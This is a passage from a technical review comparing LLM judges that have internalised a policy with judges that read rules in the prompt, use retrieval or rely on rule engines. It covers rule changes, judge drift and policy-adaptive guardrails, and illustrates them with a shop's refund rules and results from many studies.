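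One weakness of the formula is that it gives both judges the same skill at applying the rules, when training can improve that skill. For example, the small model that Wang and colleagues trained did better from memory after training than it had with the policy in its prompt before training. They also tested the trained model with the policy back in its prompt. The table compares the results for the three-stage method with PolicyRollout and GRPO, and includes Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no special training.

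| Model and prompt | Six-level trees, text only | Six-level trees with example images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, policy in prompt | 13% | 6% | 22% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no policy in prompt | 66% | 85% | 81% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, policy put back | 35% | 70% | 67% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, policy in prompt | 90% | 78% | 56% |

The trained model did better from memory than with the text in its prompt on all three tests. A closed-book model therefore doesn't always do worse, at least when it is carrying out a policy. None of these models was a judge, but following a six-level tree to the right response is similar to following nested exceptions to a verdict.

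It is much weaker evidence that removing the rules is a good idea. The untrained model could barely use the policy, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The trained model had learned to answer without the policy, and adding a long text to its prompt may have disrupted what it had learned. Liu and colleagues' agents also gained most where the original model read policies badly, and Claude 4 Sonnet, without any training, did best on the text-only trees.

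The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the model without the policy in its prompt was trained. DynaRule and the fine-tuned judge in CompliBench both improved through training while their rules stayed available. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues report could therefore come from practice on the task, whether or not the rules are in the weights. Their main comparisons don't include a model that had the policy in its prompt during both training and testing.

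A developer could separate these effects for the refund rules by training two copies of the same model on the same graded replies. One copy would have R1 to R4 in its prompt throughout, and the other would train on the rule text and then work without it. The test would include cases that need one, two and three rules, and versions of the rulebook padded with 20 or 50 unrelated rules. If the closed-book copy fell behind mainly as the chains got longer, the developer could use it only for the simple cases and send late refunds for faulty goods to the open-book copy or to a rule engine.

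## What happens when the rules change

A closed-book judge keeps applying the rules it was trained on after the company changes them. Suppose the shop extends the refund limit in R1 from 30 to 60 days. Updating an open-book judge takes a one-line edit to its prompt, but a closed-book judge needs more training. Until then, it will keep marking refunds on day 41 as violations.

A judge can go out of date when the company amends a rule or adds one, such as an R5 that bans cash refunds. It can also go out of date when the rules stay the same but the material changes, for example because a new model starts writing the replies. Someone may also try to avoid retraining by stating a new limit in the prompt, where it conflicts with the limit in the weights. Each of these cases causes different errors and needs its own test.

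### Moving the limit from 30 to 60 days

The longer limit changes the verdict on only some replies. If d is the number of days between delivery and the refund, a reply that grants a refund goes from fail to pass when

30 < d ≤ 60 and not (faulty and not disclosed)

A judge that still uses the old limit wrongly fails all of these replies and is right about the rest. If they make up 2% of the total, its accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Shortening the limit would make the judge wrongly pass some replies instead.

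The table shows what happens to the probe questions. Every reply in it includes a case number unless the table says otherwise.

| Probe question | Old answer | New answer | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normal limit for refunds is 30 days. | True | False | Swap the answers of the mirrored pair |
| Sound jacket, refund on day 41 | Fail | Pass | Change the answer |
| Kettle with the loose lid in the listing, day 41 | Fail | Pass | Change the answer and add a version on day 71 |
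| Same kettle, day 41, no case number | Fail | Pass, at most 3 | Change the answer |
| Radio with an undisclosed fault, day 41 | Pass | Pass | Move the refund to day 71 |
| Kettle with the fault mentioned only by phone, day 41 | Pass | Pass | Move the refund to day 71 |
| Sound jacket, day 12 | Pass | Pass | Keep |
| Sound jacket, day 71 | Fail | Fail | Keep |
| Recall items on R2, R3 and R4 | – | Same as before | Keep |

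The radio and the phone call are easy to overlook because their answers stay the same. Day 41 is now within the limit, so a judge that never learned R2 or R3 would get both right. Moving both to day 71 makes them test the exceptions again. The developer also needs new items for days 60 and 61. The unchanged items are still useful because new errors on them would show that the retraining had damaged something.

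The training data need the same care. An explanation such as "day 71 is past the 30-day limit" now trains the judge on the wrong rule, even though its verdict is still correct. A developer who corrects only the verdicts would leave the old limit in many of the explanations.

Adding R5 changes none of these answers if none of the refunds are in cash. But the old judge will pass every cash refund that the other rules allow, and no existing item tests for this. The developer has to write new items, including some that combine R5 with the exception for faulty goods.

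### New answers under the same rules

Even if the rulebook never changes, a judge can become less accurate when different models write the material it judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question and two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. To be scored correct, it had to pick the right answer in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

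Most of the tests used competition mathematics problems. A group of older models solved 17% to 26% of them, and a group of mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained some judges on the older models' answers and others on the newer models' answers, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning used correct verdicts with explanations from GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, and made the correct judgment more probable relative to the incorrect one. The third method combined the two.

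The prompt contained a few guidelines, such as putting correctness before style, so the study is about changing material and doesn't test whether a judge remembers a rulebook.

The table shows accuracy for judges based on Mistral-Small-24B, on problems that were not in their training data. "Old judge" means one trained on the older models' answers.

| Training method | Old judge, older answers | Old judge, newer answers | New judge, newer answers | New judge, older answers |
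|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Across all three models and methods, the old judges did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the newer answers. The same models without any judge training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on them, so the newer answers must be harder to judge. Singh and colleagues instead take the old judges' drop as a failure to generalise.

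Comparing old and new judges on the same newer answers avoids this problem. Training on newer answers raised scores by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO and 4.0 to 7.6 with both. The new judges also did well on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points below the old judges and 2.1 above them. The effects were similar but smaller in a second test, which used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

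Unfamiliar questions caused larger drops in accuracy. The Mistral judge that trained on newer answers with both methods got 81.3% right when judging new answers to problems from its training set, and 71.1% on other problems. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so training must have caused the gap. The judge had probably memorised something about the problems, such as their solutions. A refund judge could do better on the products and faults in its training cases than on the shop's next range of products.

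The researchers also tried continual training, which updates an old judge with newer answers instead of starting again from the original model. They gave the DPO judges one extra pass through the newer data. Accuracy on newer answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral, and didn't change for Ministral-8B. The judges trained only on newer answers still scored about four points higher in each case.

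The study concludes that continual training removes most of the advantage of training afresh for two of the models, but its own accuracy figures contradict this. The update did keep the judges' scores on older answers within two points of their earlier level. One pass may have been too few, since the original training used three. A developer who updates a refund judge this way should compare it with one trained afresh on the corrected cases.

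### Grading by an unfamiliar rubric

A judge may also have to apply a criterion for which it has no graded examples. *When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 500 school essays that people had graded from 0 to 4 on six criteria, such as dealing with counterarguments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the criteria and tested it on the other two, repeating this until every criterion had been left out of training. The prompt included the new criterion's description. A closed-book judge, which doesn't see the description, would have no way of knowing what to grade.

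They compared three kinds of training data:

- **No labels:** the training data left out the test essays entirely.
- **Pseudo labels:** a model graded the test essays on the four familiar criteria, and a second model trained on those grades as well.
- **Gold labels:** the training data included people's grades for the test essays on the four familiar criteria.

The main measure was macro F1. For each grade, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that grade with how often it gave that grade to essays that deserved it. Macro F1 averages these scores across the grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

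| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37% | 0.22 |
| Llama, no labels | 40% | 0.35 |
| Llama, pseudo labels | 41% | 0.38 |
| Llama, gold labels | 47% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 49% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 53% | 0.45 |

Training on other criteria raised the no-labels model's accuracy by less than three points. Its macro F1 rose more because the untrained model had given nearly every essay one of a few common grades, and training taught it to use the whole scale.

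The researchers also had the model rate six general traits along with the grade, such as how clearly an essay states its main point. This raised the no-labels model's macro F1 to 0.40, but it didn't consistently help when the training data included grades for the test essays.

The gold-labels result is too optimistic for most judges. It assumes someone has already graded the same essays on other criteria, and those grades may reveal which essays are good in general. A refund judge gets new replies every day, so the no-labels test is closer to its situation. But grading critical thinking is much more subjective than checking whether a refund was in cash, so a clear new rule should transfer better.

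### Putting the rules back in the prompt

A company may not be able to fix an outdated judge by adding "the limit is now 60 days" to its prompt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, some agents failed every task after this kind of correction. *When Context Returns* tested 14 combinations of models and tasks and found that even repeating the original rules can cause errors.

The researchers used on-policy distillation to train models to work without a text, such as a system prompt or advice about a game. Then they put the text back and measured

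harm = P(wrong with the text | right without it)

In 8 of the 14 combinations, the text lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. Before training, the system prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the model got 74.8% right without the prompt but only 65.3% with it, and the harm was 15.7%.

One cause is that ordinary distillation trains the model only on prompts that leave out the rules, so nothing in the loss controls how it responds when the prompt includes them.

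The effect was smaller on the task most like judging, classifying posts as harmful or not. Putting the prompt back changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less for three models and raised it by nearly four for the fourth. Even so, 5% to 8% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong. The averages mostly didn't show this because verdicts on other posts improved, so a developer should compare verdicts case by case.

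The proposed remedy is No-Context Anchoring, which adds a second term to the distillation loss:

L = L_distillation + β E_x [ KL( sg[p_θ(y | x)] ‖ p_θ(y | x, c) ) ]

Here x is the case, c the text and y the response. The new term measures how far the model's answer probabilities with the text are from those without it. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the probabilities without the text fixed, so training on this term adjusts only the probabilities with the text. The term's weight, β (beta), was 0.5 in most tests.

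The term also limits how much the text can affect accuracy. Averaged over cases, the change in the probability of a correct answer is at most

√(KL / 2)

where KL is the average divergence in the new term. If it is 0.02, the probability can change by at most 10 points on average.

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 points on average across all 14. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on medical questions with the prompt from 65.3% to 75.3%, and reduced the harm to 1.6%. But anchoring can also remove the benefit of useful advice. In one game, a small model won 73% of the time without the advice and 87% with it. After anchored training, it won 75% without the advice and only 70% with it. Each result comes from a single training run.

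The remedy could make an amended rule harder to apply because it trains the model to respond as though the text were absent. A refund judge that has learned to ignore R1 to R4 in its prompt may also ignore a version of R1 with a 60-day limit. The study put back only the original texts, so it doesn't settle this. Models can sometimes follow conflicting rules, since the best ones that Wang and colleagues trained could follow many altered conditions. A developer who plans to amend rules in the prompt should include amended rules in training and test them on refunds between days 31 and 60.

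### Judges trained to read any policy

Other developers train a judge to apply whatever policy is in its prompt. The training examples have to be ones the judge can't label reliably without reading the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE, a content filter with nine billion parameters, on contradictory examples, in which the same post breaks one policy and complies with another.

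This works because the model has to use the policy to reach a low loss. Suppose that half of the policies in the training data allow a refund on day 41 and half forbid it. A model that ignores the policy can at best give each verdict a probability of 50%, so its loss on these cases can't fall below −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

CoPE had an F1 score of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment on posts and policy variations kept out of its training data, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o. The method needs policies clear enough for independent readers to reach the same verdict. If a policy is vague, the model can get many answers right from a general sense of what is offensive.

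**AdaGuard** checks records of what AI agents did. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built its dataset, AdaptiveSafety, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the record the same, as in a counterfactual rule test. Others keep the policy and change the agent's actions. The model has to explain its verdict and list every rule the agent broke.

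On 1,000 test examples, AdaGuard-8B gave the right verdict 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for GPT-5.2. Its list of broken rules was exactly right 77.1% of the time. AdaGuard is built on Qwen3Guard-Gen, a filter with fixed categories of harm. The 8B version of that filter scored only 58.9%, even with the policies in its prompt. A model specialised in one set of categories can evidently still learn to apply others.

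AdaGuard-8B did less well on DynaBench, whose rules come from a different project. It got 76.8% right, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On AdaptiveSafety, DynaGuard-8B scored only 64.1%. Each model did better on the test that resembled its training data. The smallest AdaGuard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety but 51.4% on DynaBench, about what guessing would give. It had probably learned the patterns of one dataset more than how to read a policy.

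**RubriX** chooses between the levels of a marking scheme. It converts the case and each level's description separately into lists of numbers, and scores level k as

s_k = 100 × cos(f(x), g(ℓ_k))

where x is the case, ℓ_k is the description, f and g are the trained conversions, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The level with the highest score wins. Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained it on 2,284 criteria and limited the public data to 25 examples of each, which makes it hard to do well by memorising a few of them.

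On criteria and descriptions absent from its training data, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, and 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model for choosing between options. These criteria came from the same sources as the training data. On eight other datasets, all labelled by people, Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six, with a 14-point lead on checklists for legal answers. RubriX processes each description separately, so a company would have to write the combined effect of R1 to R3 into the descriptions of "pass" and "fail".

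**Image filters** show what can go wrong when the training data contain only one policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) edited unsafe images to remove only the offending detail, then had people label the originals and the edited versions under five policies. The policies range from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with each policy in its prompt, measured by accuracy for the policy that allows everything and by F1 for the other four.

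| Training | Most permissive | Mainstream | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% | 70% |
| Supervised, permissive policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised, strictest policy | 41% | 73% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning, permissive policy | 50% | 71% | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning, strictest policy | 42% | 72% | 73% |

After supervised training on the permissive policy, where every label was "safe", the model called every image safe. This is an extreme case, because the model could fit those labels without using its input. Training on the strictest policy is a better example of specialisation. It raised the model's score on that policy by 14 points and made it slightly worse on the permissive one.

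Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it also taught the model less. The researchers' best version, trained by reinforcement learning on edited images, averaged 49.4% across the five policies. The untrained model averaged 48.7%, so the main benefit was avoiding the harm that narrow training can do. QwenGuard-7B, an existing filter trained with supervised learning, averaged 32.8%.

### Learning a rulebook or learning to read one

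A closed-book judge learns one rulebook, while models such as AdaGuard learn to read rulebooks. When R1 changes, a policy-reading judge needs only the new text. RubriX has to convert the new descriptions once, which takes about 0.4 seconds for five descriptions of 3,000 tokens each. The developer of a closed-book judge has to correct the training cases, retrain the model and test it again. Until the new version is ready, the old one will produce roughly

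wrong verdicts = share of replies affected × replies per day × days of delay

If the amendment affects 2% of 10,000 daily replies, a five-day delay leads to 1,000 wrong verdicts. The company could avoid most of them by sending refunds between days 31 and 60 to human reviewers, because dates are easy to check. It would be harder to pick out the affected cases if the amendment changed what counts as written disclosure.

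A flexible judge needs extra computation to process the rules, and it may also be less accurate than a specialist, as the image model's gain from training only on the strictest policy suggests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also have difficulty applying several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy in the prompt. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

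Some systems also need smaller updates when a policy changes. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model summarises images or video as text and another applies the policy to the summary, so a new policy requires retraining only the second model. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) classify content by comparing it with a library of earlier decisions. When the policy changes, the company updates the library instead of retraining a model. With the longer refund limit, it would have to relabel old decisions about refund requests made between days 31 and 60.

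A refund judge could learn the exceptions in training but read the current limit in each prompt. Its training cases would use limits of 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, so that the same refund passes under one limit and fails under another. The judge would no longer be fully closed-book, but the line with the limit would add only a few tokens. The shop could change the limit without retraining, although a change to R2 or R3 would still require a new version of the judge.

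## What rules in the prompt, retrieval and rule engines add

Putting the current refund limit in each prompt prevents a closed-book judge from applying an old one. The judge can still get the kettle reply wrong because it fails to recall R3 or miscounts the days since delivery, and it can reach a verdict that nobody can trace to a rule. Rules in the prompt, retrieval and rule engines each remove some of these problems. None of the studies below compared all three with a closed-book judge on the same rulebook, so the evidence comes from a mix of judges, question-answering systems and programs.

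### Written criteria in the prompt

A judge doesn't have to recall a rule from training if the rule is in its prompt. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much written criteria help, using 1,147 pairs of answers to the same question. They favoured pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. Experts wrote two to ten yes/no checks for each question without seeing the answers. The judges chose the better answer using no criteria, criteria they wrote themselves, or the experts' criteria.

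| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without criteria, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Using the experts' criteria instead of the judges' own raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points.

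When models wrote the criteria, they recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' checks across five ways of generating them, and most of the models' checks matched none of the experts'. For example, one user asked for Java code that would convert every possible SQL database query into another format. The experts' criteria required the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's criteria instead required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and the judge rejected an answer that admitted this limit.

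The gain for a refund judge would probably be smaller. Each set of expert checks covers a single question, so it also shows what matters in that case. R1 to R4 are the same for every reply, so the judge still has to work out that the listing is relevant. The judges in the first column also had no training on the criteria, whereas a closed-book judge has been trained on its rules. The results are therefore a better guide to how a judge performs when it has to make up a standard, as it might if its training never covered disclosed faults.

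Even with the experts' criteria, the judges chose wrongly in 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of these pairs may be debatable, but in others the judge noticed a failed requirement and then ignored it. In one pair, the criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide one, but chose B because it explained the problem better. Claude Haiku made the same kind of mistake in the poker test.

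### Criteria learned from graded examples

A company may have many graded replies but no written account of how its graders decide. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (Meng and Mao, 2025) presents a way to recover the graders' rules from their grades. A language model proposes criteria, such as how well an essay is organised, and a guide to scoring each one. A search procedure tries adding criteria and making them stricter or more lenient, and favours changes that bring the model's scores closer to people's. This step used 200 graded examples.

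They then put the learned rules in a judge's prompt, either without further training or with reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge for scoring close to human scores. The trained judge still reads the rules, so it isn't closed-book. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on school essays and product reviews. Kappa measures agreement with human scores, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

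| Method | Essays (kappa, higher is better) | Reviews (average error in stars, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Score directly | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Write own criteria first | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| Learned rules in prompt | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Learned rules in prompt, with reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.02 | 1.93 |

The learned rules alone helped a little with the essays and hardly at all with the reviews. Training the model to apply them helped with both. Ordinary fine-tuning, the method closest to training a judge on marked cases, made the model worse. That result is hard to trust because two small specialist models also had kappas near zero on the essays, which suggests a problem with the comparison's setup.

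A company can also read the learned rules. If the rules distilled from graded refunds don't mention disclosure, the graders may have overlooked R3, or the examples may contain no disclosed faults. For the essays, the best rules covered five aspects of writing, all from the six that human experts had chosen. However, the researchers had given the model those six aspects when it proposed candidate rules, so the search only had to pick them out of a longer list.

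### Correct citation rules and wrong citations

Retrieval can also supply a forgotten rule, but the judge still has to apply it. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested this step with the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages on citing legal sources in the United States. They gave models the full details of a source and asked them to write the citation. The models were following rules rather than judging by them, but the rules are very detailed and each citation has a known correct form.

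Without the rules, six leading models got 43% of the citations right on average. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42.2% with reasoning off and 47.5% with it on. The researchers then chose the relevant rules themselves and put them in its prompt, so the model didn't depend on a search to find them. With reasoning off, its accuracy rose to 63.1%.

This removed more than a third of the errors, though the researchers call the gain modest. The effect depended heavily on the type of source. Accuracy rose from 33% to 79% for legislative documents such as committee reports, but stayed at 10.5% for statutes cited from electronic databases. A citation counted as wrong if it was missing even one italic, and a refund judge wouldn't need that much precision. But the researchers had supplied the rules, so a failure to find them can't explain the remaining errors.

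In another version, GPT-5.6 Sol only identified the type of source and filled in a form with the names, dates and page numbers. A program then applied the citation rules, and 85.5% of the citations were right. Given correctly completed forms, the program got every citation in the test right, as well as 98.2% of 228 new ones, so the errors in the test came from filling in the forms. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six models, went from 23% without help to 77% with the program, compared with 51% for the best model without help.

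### A score that hardly changes without the rules

*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval with the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. The system searches 13,705 passages and gives up to ten to a small language model, which answers a question about the rules.

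Training the search model and combining it with keyword matching raised the share of relevant passages found in the top ten results from 26% to 77%. The search can still often miss an exception. If a case needs three rules and the search has an independent 77% chance of finding each one, all three reach the model only 46% of the time. A company with a rulebook as short as R1 to R4 can avoid this problem by putting all its rules in the prompt.

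The researchers also ran two of the models without any passages. These were general models with no training on the rulebooks, so they weren't working from internalised rules. The answers were scored with a measure called RePASs:

score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E is how well the answer's sentences follow from the retrieved passages, C is how strongly those sentences contradict the passages, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Both rows use the retrieved passages for scoring, but the model received them only for the first row.

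| Passages in prompt | E | C | O | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |

The scores differ by only 0.011, as they did for the other model. Yet the answers written without passages cited nothing, left out binding conditions and misstated obligations. They covered far fewer obligations, but their vagueness meant they contained fewer contradictions, which offset most of the loss in score. A refund assistant could benefit in the same way by writing that late refunds "are subject to the applicable conditions", which agrees with the rulebook but doesn't settle whether the shop should refund the kettle.

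Another weakness of RePASs is that it compares an answer only with the passages the search found. If the search returned R1 and R2 but missed R3, an answer that wrongly allowed the kettle refund would match those passages perfectly.

Similar scores for a closed-book judge and one that reads the rules may therefore mean only that the test doesn't detect the difference between them. A developer can check by running the same test on the model from before it was trained on the rules. If that model scores about as well as the trained judge, the test isn't measuring knowledge of the rules. Comparing verdicts with an answer key also avoids rewarding vague answers.

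### Judges that can run code

A judge can have the right rule and still miscalculate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges called TIR-Judge to write and run short Python programs while assessing answers. In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words, and a judge without code reports 392 words for a 321-word poem and passes it. Another task requires the letter O to appear at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B counts 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, but the code finds 58 and 60.

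Without training, Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from access to Python when choosing the correct answer from a pair, with 65.5% accuracy without code and 65.7% with it. When it scored answers one at a time, code lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. After reinforcement learning, one version reached 75.7% on pairs and 70.3% on single answers. It received the full reward only if its verdict was correct, its output was in the right format and its code ran without errors.

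Some of that gain comes from training, whether or not the judge can run code. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the training with code switched off. Judges with code did better on reasoning and on following exact instructions, while judges without it did slightly better on chat and safety, which require little calculation.

A closed-book judge could use a date calculator and remain closed-book, because the calculator contains no refund rules. It would reliably count the 41 days since delivery. But if the judge mistakenly entered the date the shop dispatched the kettle, the calculator would count from the wrong day. The judge would also still have to decide whether the listing counts as written disclosure.

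### Facts from a model, verdicts from logic

A rule engine applies the rules as well as doing the arithmetic. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) built one to check confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. A language model turns each rule into a logical formula and a set of true/false questions. One of their example rules concerns how soon the parties must confirm spoken disclosures in writing, and one of its questions is whether the deadline is ten days or less. For each new contract, a model answers the questions from the relevant clauses, and a logic solver determines whether the contract breaks the rule. The questions are about the contract, so the model answering them doesn't need to know the policy or decide whether the contract complies.

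The company's legal team had verified the correct decisions for 95 policies and five contracts, a total of 475 decisions. With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, PolicyGuard had an F1 score of 74% for finding breaches. When GPT-4.1 read the full policy and contract and made the decisions directly, it scored 42% to 43%, depending on the prompt. On four of the five contracts, fewer than a third of the breaches it reported with a plain prompt were real.

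PolicyGuard was also more consistent, making 92.1% of decisions correctly in all ten repeated runs, compared with 69.1% for the plain prompt. Giving GPT-4.1 only the most relevant parts of each contract didn't improve its F1 score, so contract length doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

PolicyGuard's accuracy gain comes from both its logic solver and an earlier step that rewrites each policy in more precise words. Adding this wording to GPT-4.1's prompt raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. The full system reached 93.4%, so the clearer wording accounts for about half of the gain. A company could try rewriting its policies first, which would also help a closed-book judge if the developer trained it on the clearer text.

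These results come from one company's policy. The study also notes that PolicyGuard has no special way to represent missing information. This could matter for R3, because a model given only some of the documents might answer that the seller disclosed nothing when the disclosure is in a listing it didn't receive.

### Turning regulations into programs

Someone also has to encode the rules, and language models often do this badly. In *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) created 307 programming tasks from Chinese financial regulations, with tests that check the code. In 215 tasks, the model only has to fill in one or two missing lines. The 58 hardest tasks require a whole program and are closer to encoding a rulebook. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded on its first attempt, with one worked example in the prompt.

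| What the model received | All tasks | Whole programs |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the regulation | 53% | 1% |
| Regulation broken into parts by experts | 61% | 35% |
| Parts and reasoning steps | 78% | 59% |

The model could write almost no complete programs from the regulation's text alone. It did much better when experts had already identified whom a rule covers, when it applies and what it requires. Experts had also checked the reasoning steps, which explain how to get from the regulation to the code, so the 59% depends on a lot of human work. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

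Li and colleagues traced 45% of failures to mistakes in identifying the regulation's structure, especially how its parts relate to one another. A similar mistake with the refund rules would be to treat R3 as another exception to R1, when it actually limits R2:

fail = late and not faulty and not disclosed

This program would pass the kettle reply every time, and the log would make the verdict look properly reasoned. But a developer can find this kind of error by running the program on all six combinations of facts and comparing the results with verdicts worked out by hand. The program's verdict would be wrong for the late refund for a disclosed fault.

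### Errors outside the encoded rules

A correctly encoded rule engine can still miss errors that none of its rules cover. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated refund desk, where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before it issues a refund. Its final reply may claim only what its records support. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy, producing 50 examples of each of six error types.

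An eight-rule program and Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, each checked every run. The model's prompt contained the procedure and instructions to check each step. The table shows how many of the 50 errors the program and the model each caught.

| Error | Rule checker | Model checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 50 | 50 |
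| Issued a refund without checking eligibility | 50 | 50 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped too early | 50 | 48 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 9 |

Neither flagged any of the 100 correct runs. The rule checker missed every error of two types because none of its rules required a full sequence of steps or checked the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a rule for the sequence, which caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged none of the correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Some of those runs may have contained errors, but a rule that rejects more than half of the runs would be hard to use without further checking.

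The model filled one of the checker's gaps but helped little with the other. It caught the invented promise of a voucher in all eight cases, but only one of the 42 cases with the other three promises. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in its records. The model went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. A company that cares about such claims would need a separate check of the reply.

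Inserted errors were also easier to catch than natural ones. Of the 60 runs by the real agent, 13 failed the original checks, all because the agent stopped too early. In a later test, the model flagged only six of these 13, but 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wasn't a usable judge even with the procedure in its prompt, because it flagged 397 of the 400 simulated runs, including every correct one.

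### The kettle case in four arrangements

The table shows where each arrangement can go wrong when judging the reply that grants the kettle refund on day 41.

| Step | Closed-book judge | Rules in prompt | Retrieval | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have R1 to R3 in their current form | Can err if training missed R3 or used an old limit | Can err only if the text is out of date | Can err if the search misses R3 or the store is out of date | Can err if someone encoded a rule wrongly or didn't update it |
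| Find the disclosure in the listing | Can err | Can err | Can err | Can err, because a model usually supplies the facts |
| Compare day 41 with the limit | Can err | Can err | Can err | Correct if the dates are correct |
| Apply R1 to R3 in the right order | Can err | Can err | Can err | Correct if the code is correct |

In all four arrangements, the model can miss the disclosure. If it overlooks the loose lid in the listing, the rule engine will receive "disclosed in writing: no" and pass the reply. Judges that made the same mistake but applied the rules correctly would also pass it. Other factual mistakes may not change the verdict. If the model classifies a loose lid as not a fault, the engine still fails the reply, because a late refund for a sound item breaks R1.

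The cause of a wrong pass is easiest to find with the rule engine, because its log would show the mistaken entry for disclosure, and hardest with a closed-book judge, because the error could also come from a failure to recall R3.

### Which arrangement suits which rule

A company can use different arrangements for different rules. For example, it could encode the refund limit and its exceptions, and have a model judge whether a reply is polite. The table compares the options for four types of rule and marks each point as measured or inferred. The measurements come from different models and tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The trained agents in the second row carried out policies rather than using them to judge.

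| Type of rule | Closed-book judge | Rules in prompt | Retrieval | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit, such as 30 days | Inferred: suitable if the limit rarely changes and the arithmetic is simple | Measured: Claude Haiku misapplied a numeric poker rule in 11% to 14% of decisions | Inferred: similar to rules in the prompt, because one passage is usually enough | Measured: code gave correct counts in examples where text-only judges failed, as Xu and colleagues report. Inferred: code would be as reliable for dates |
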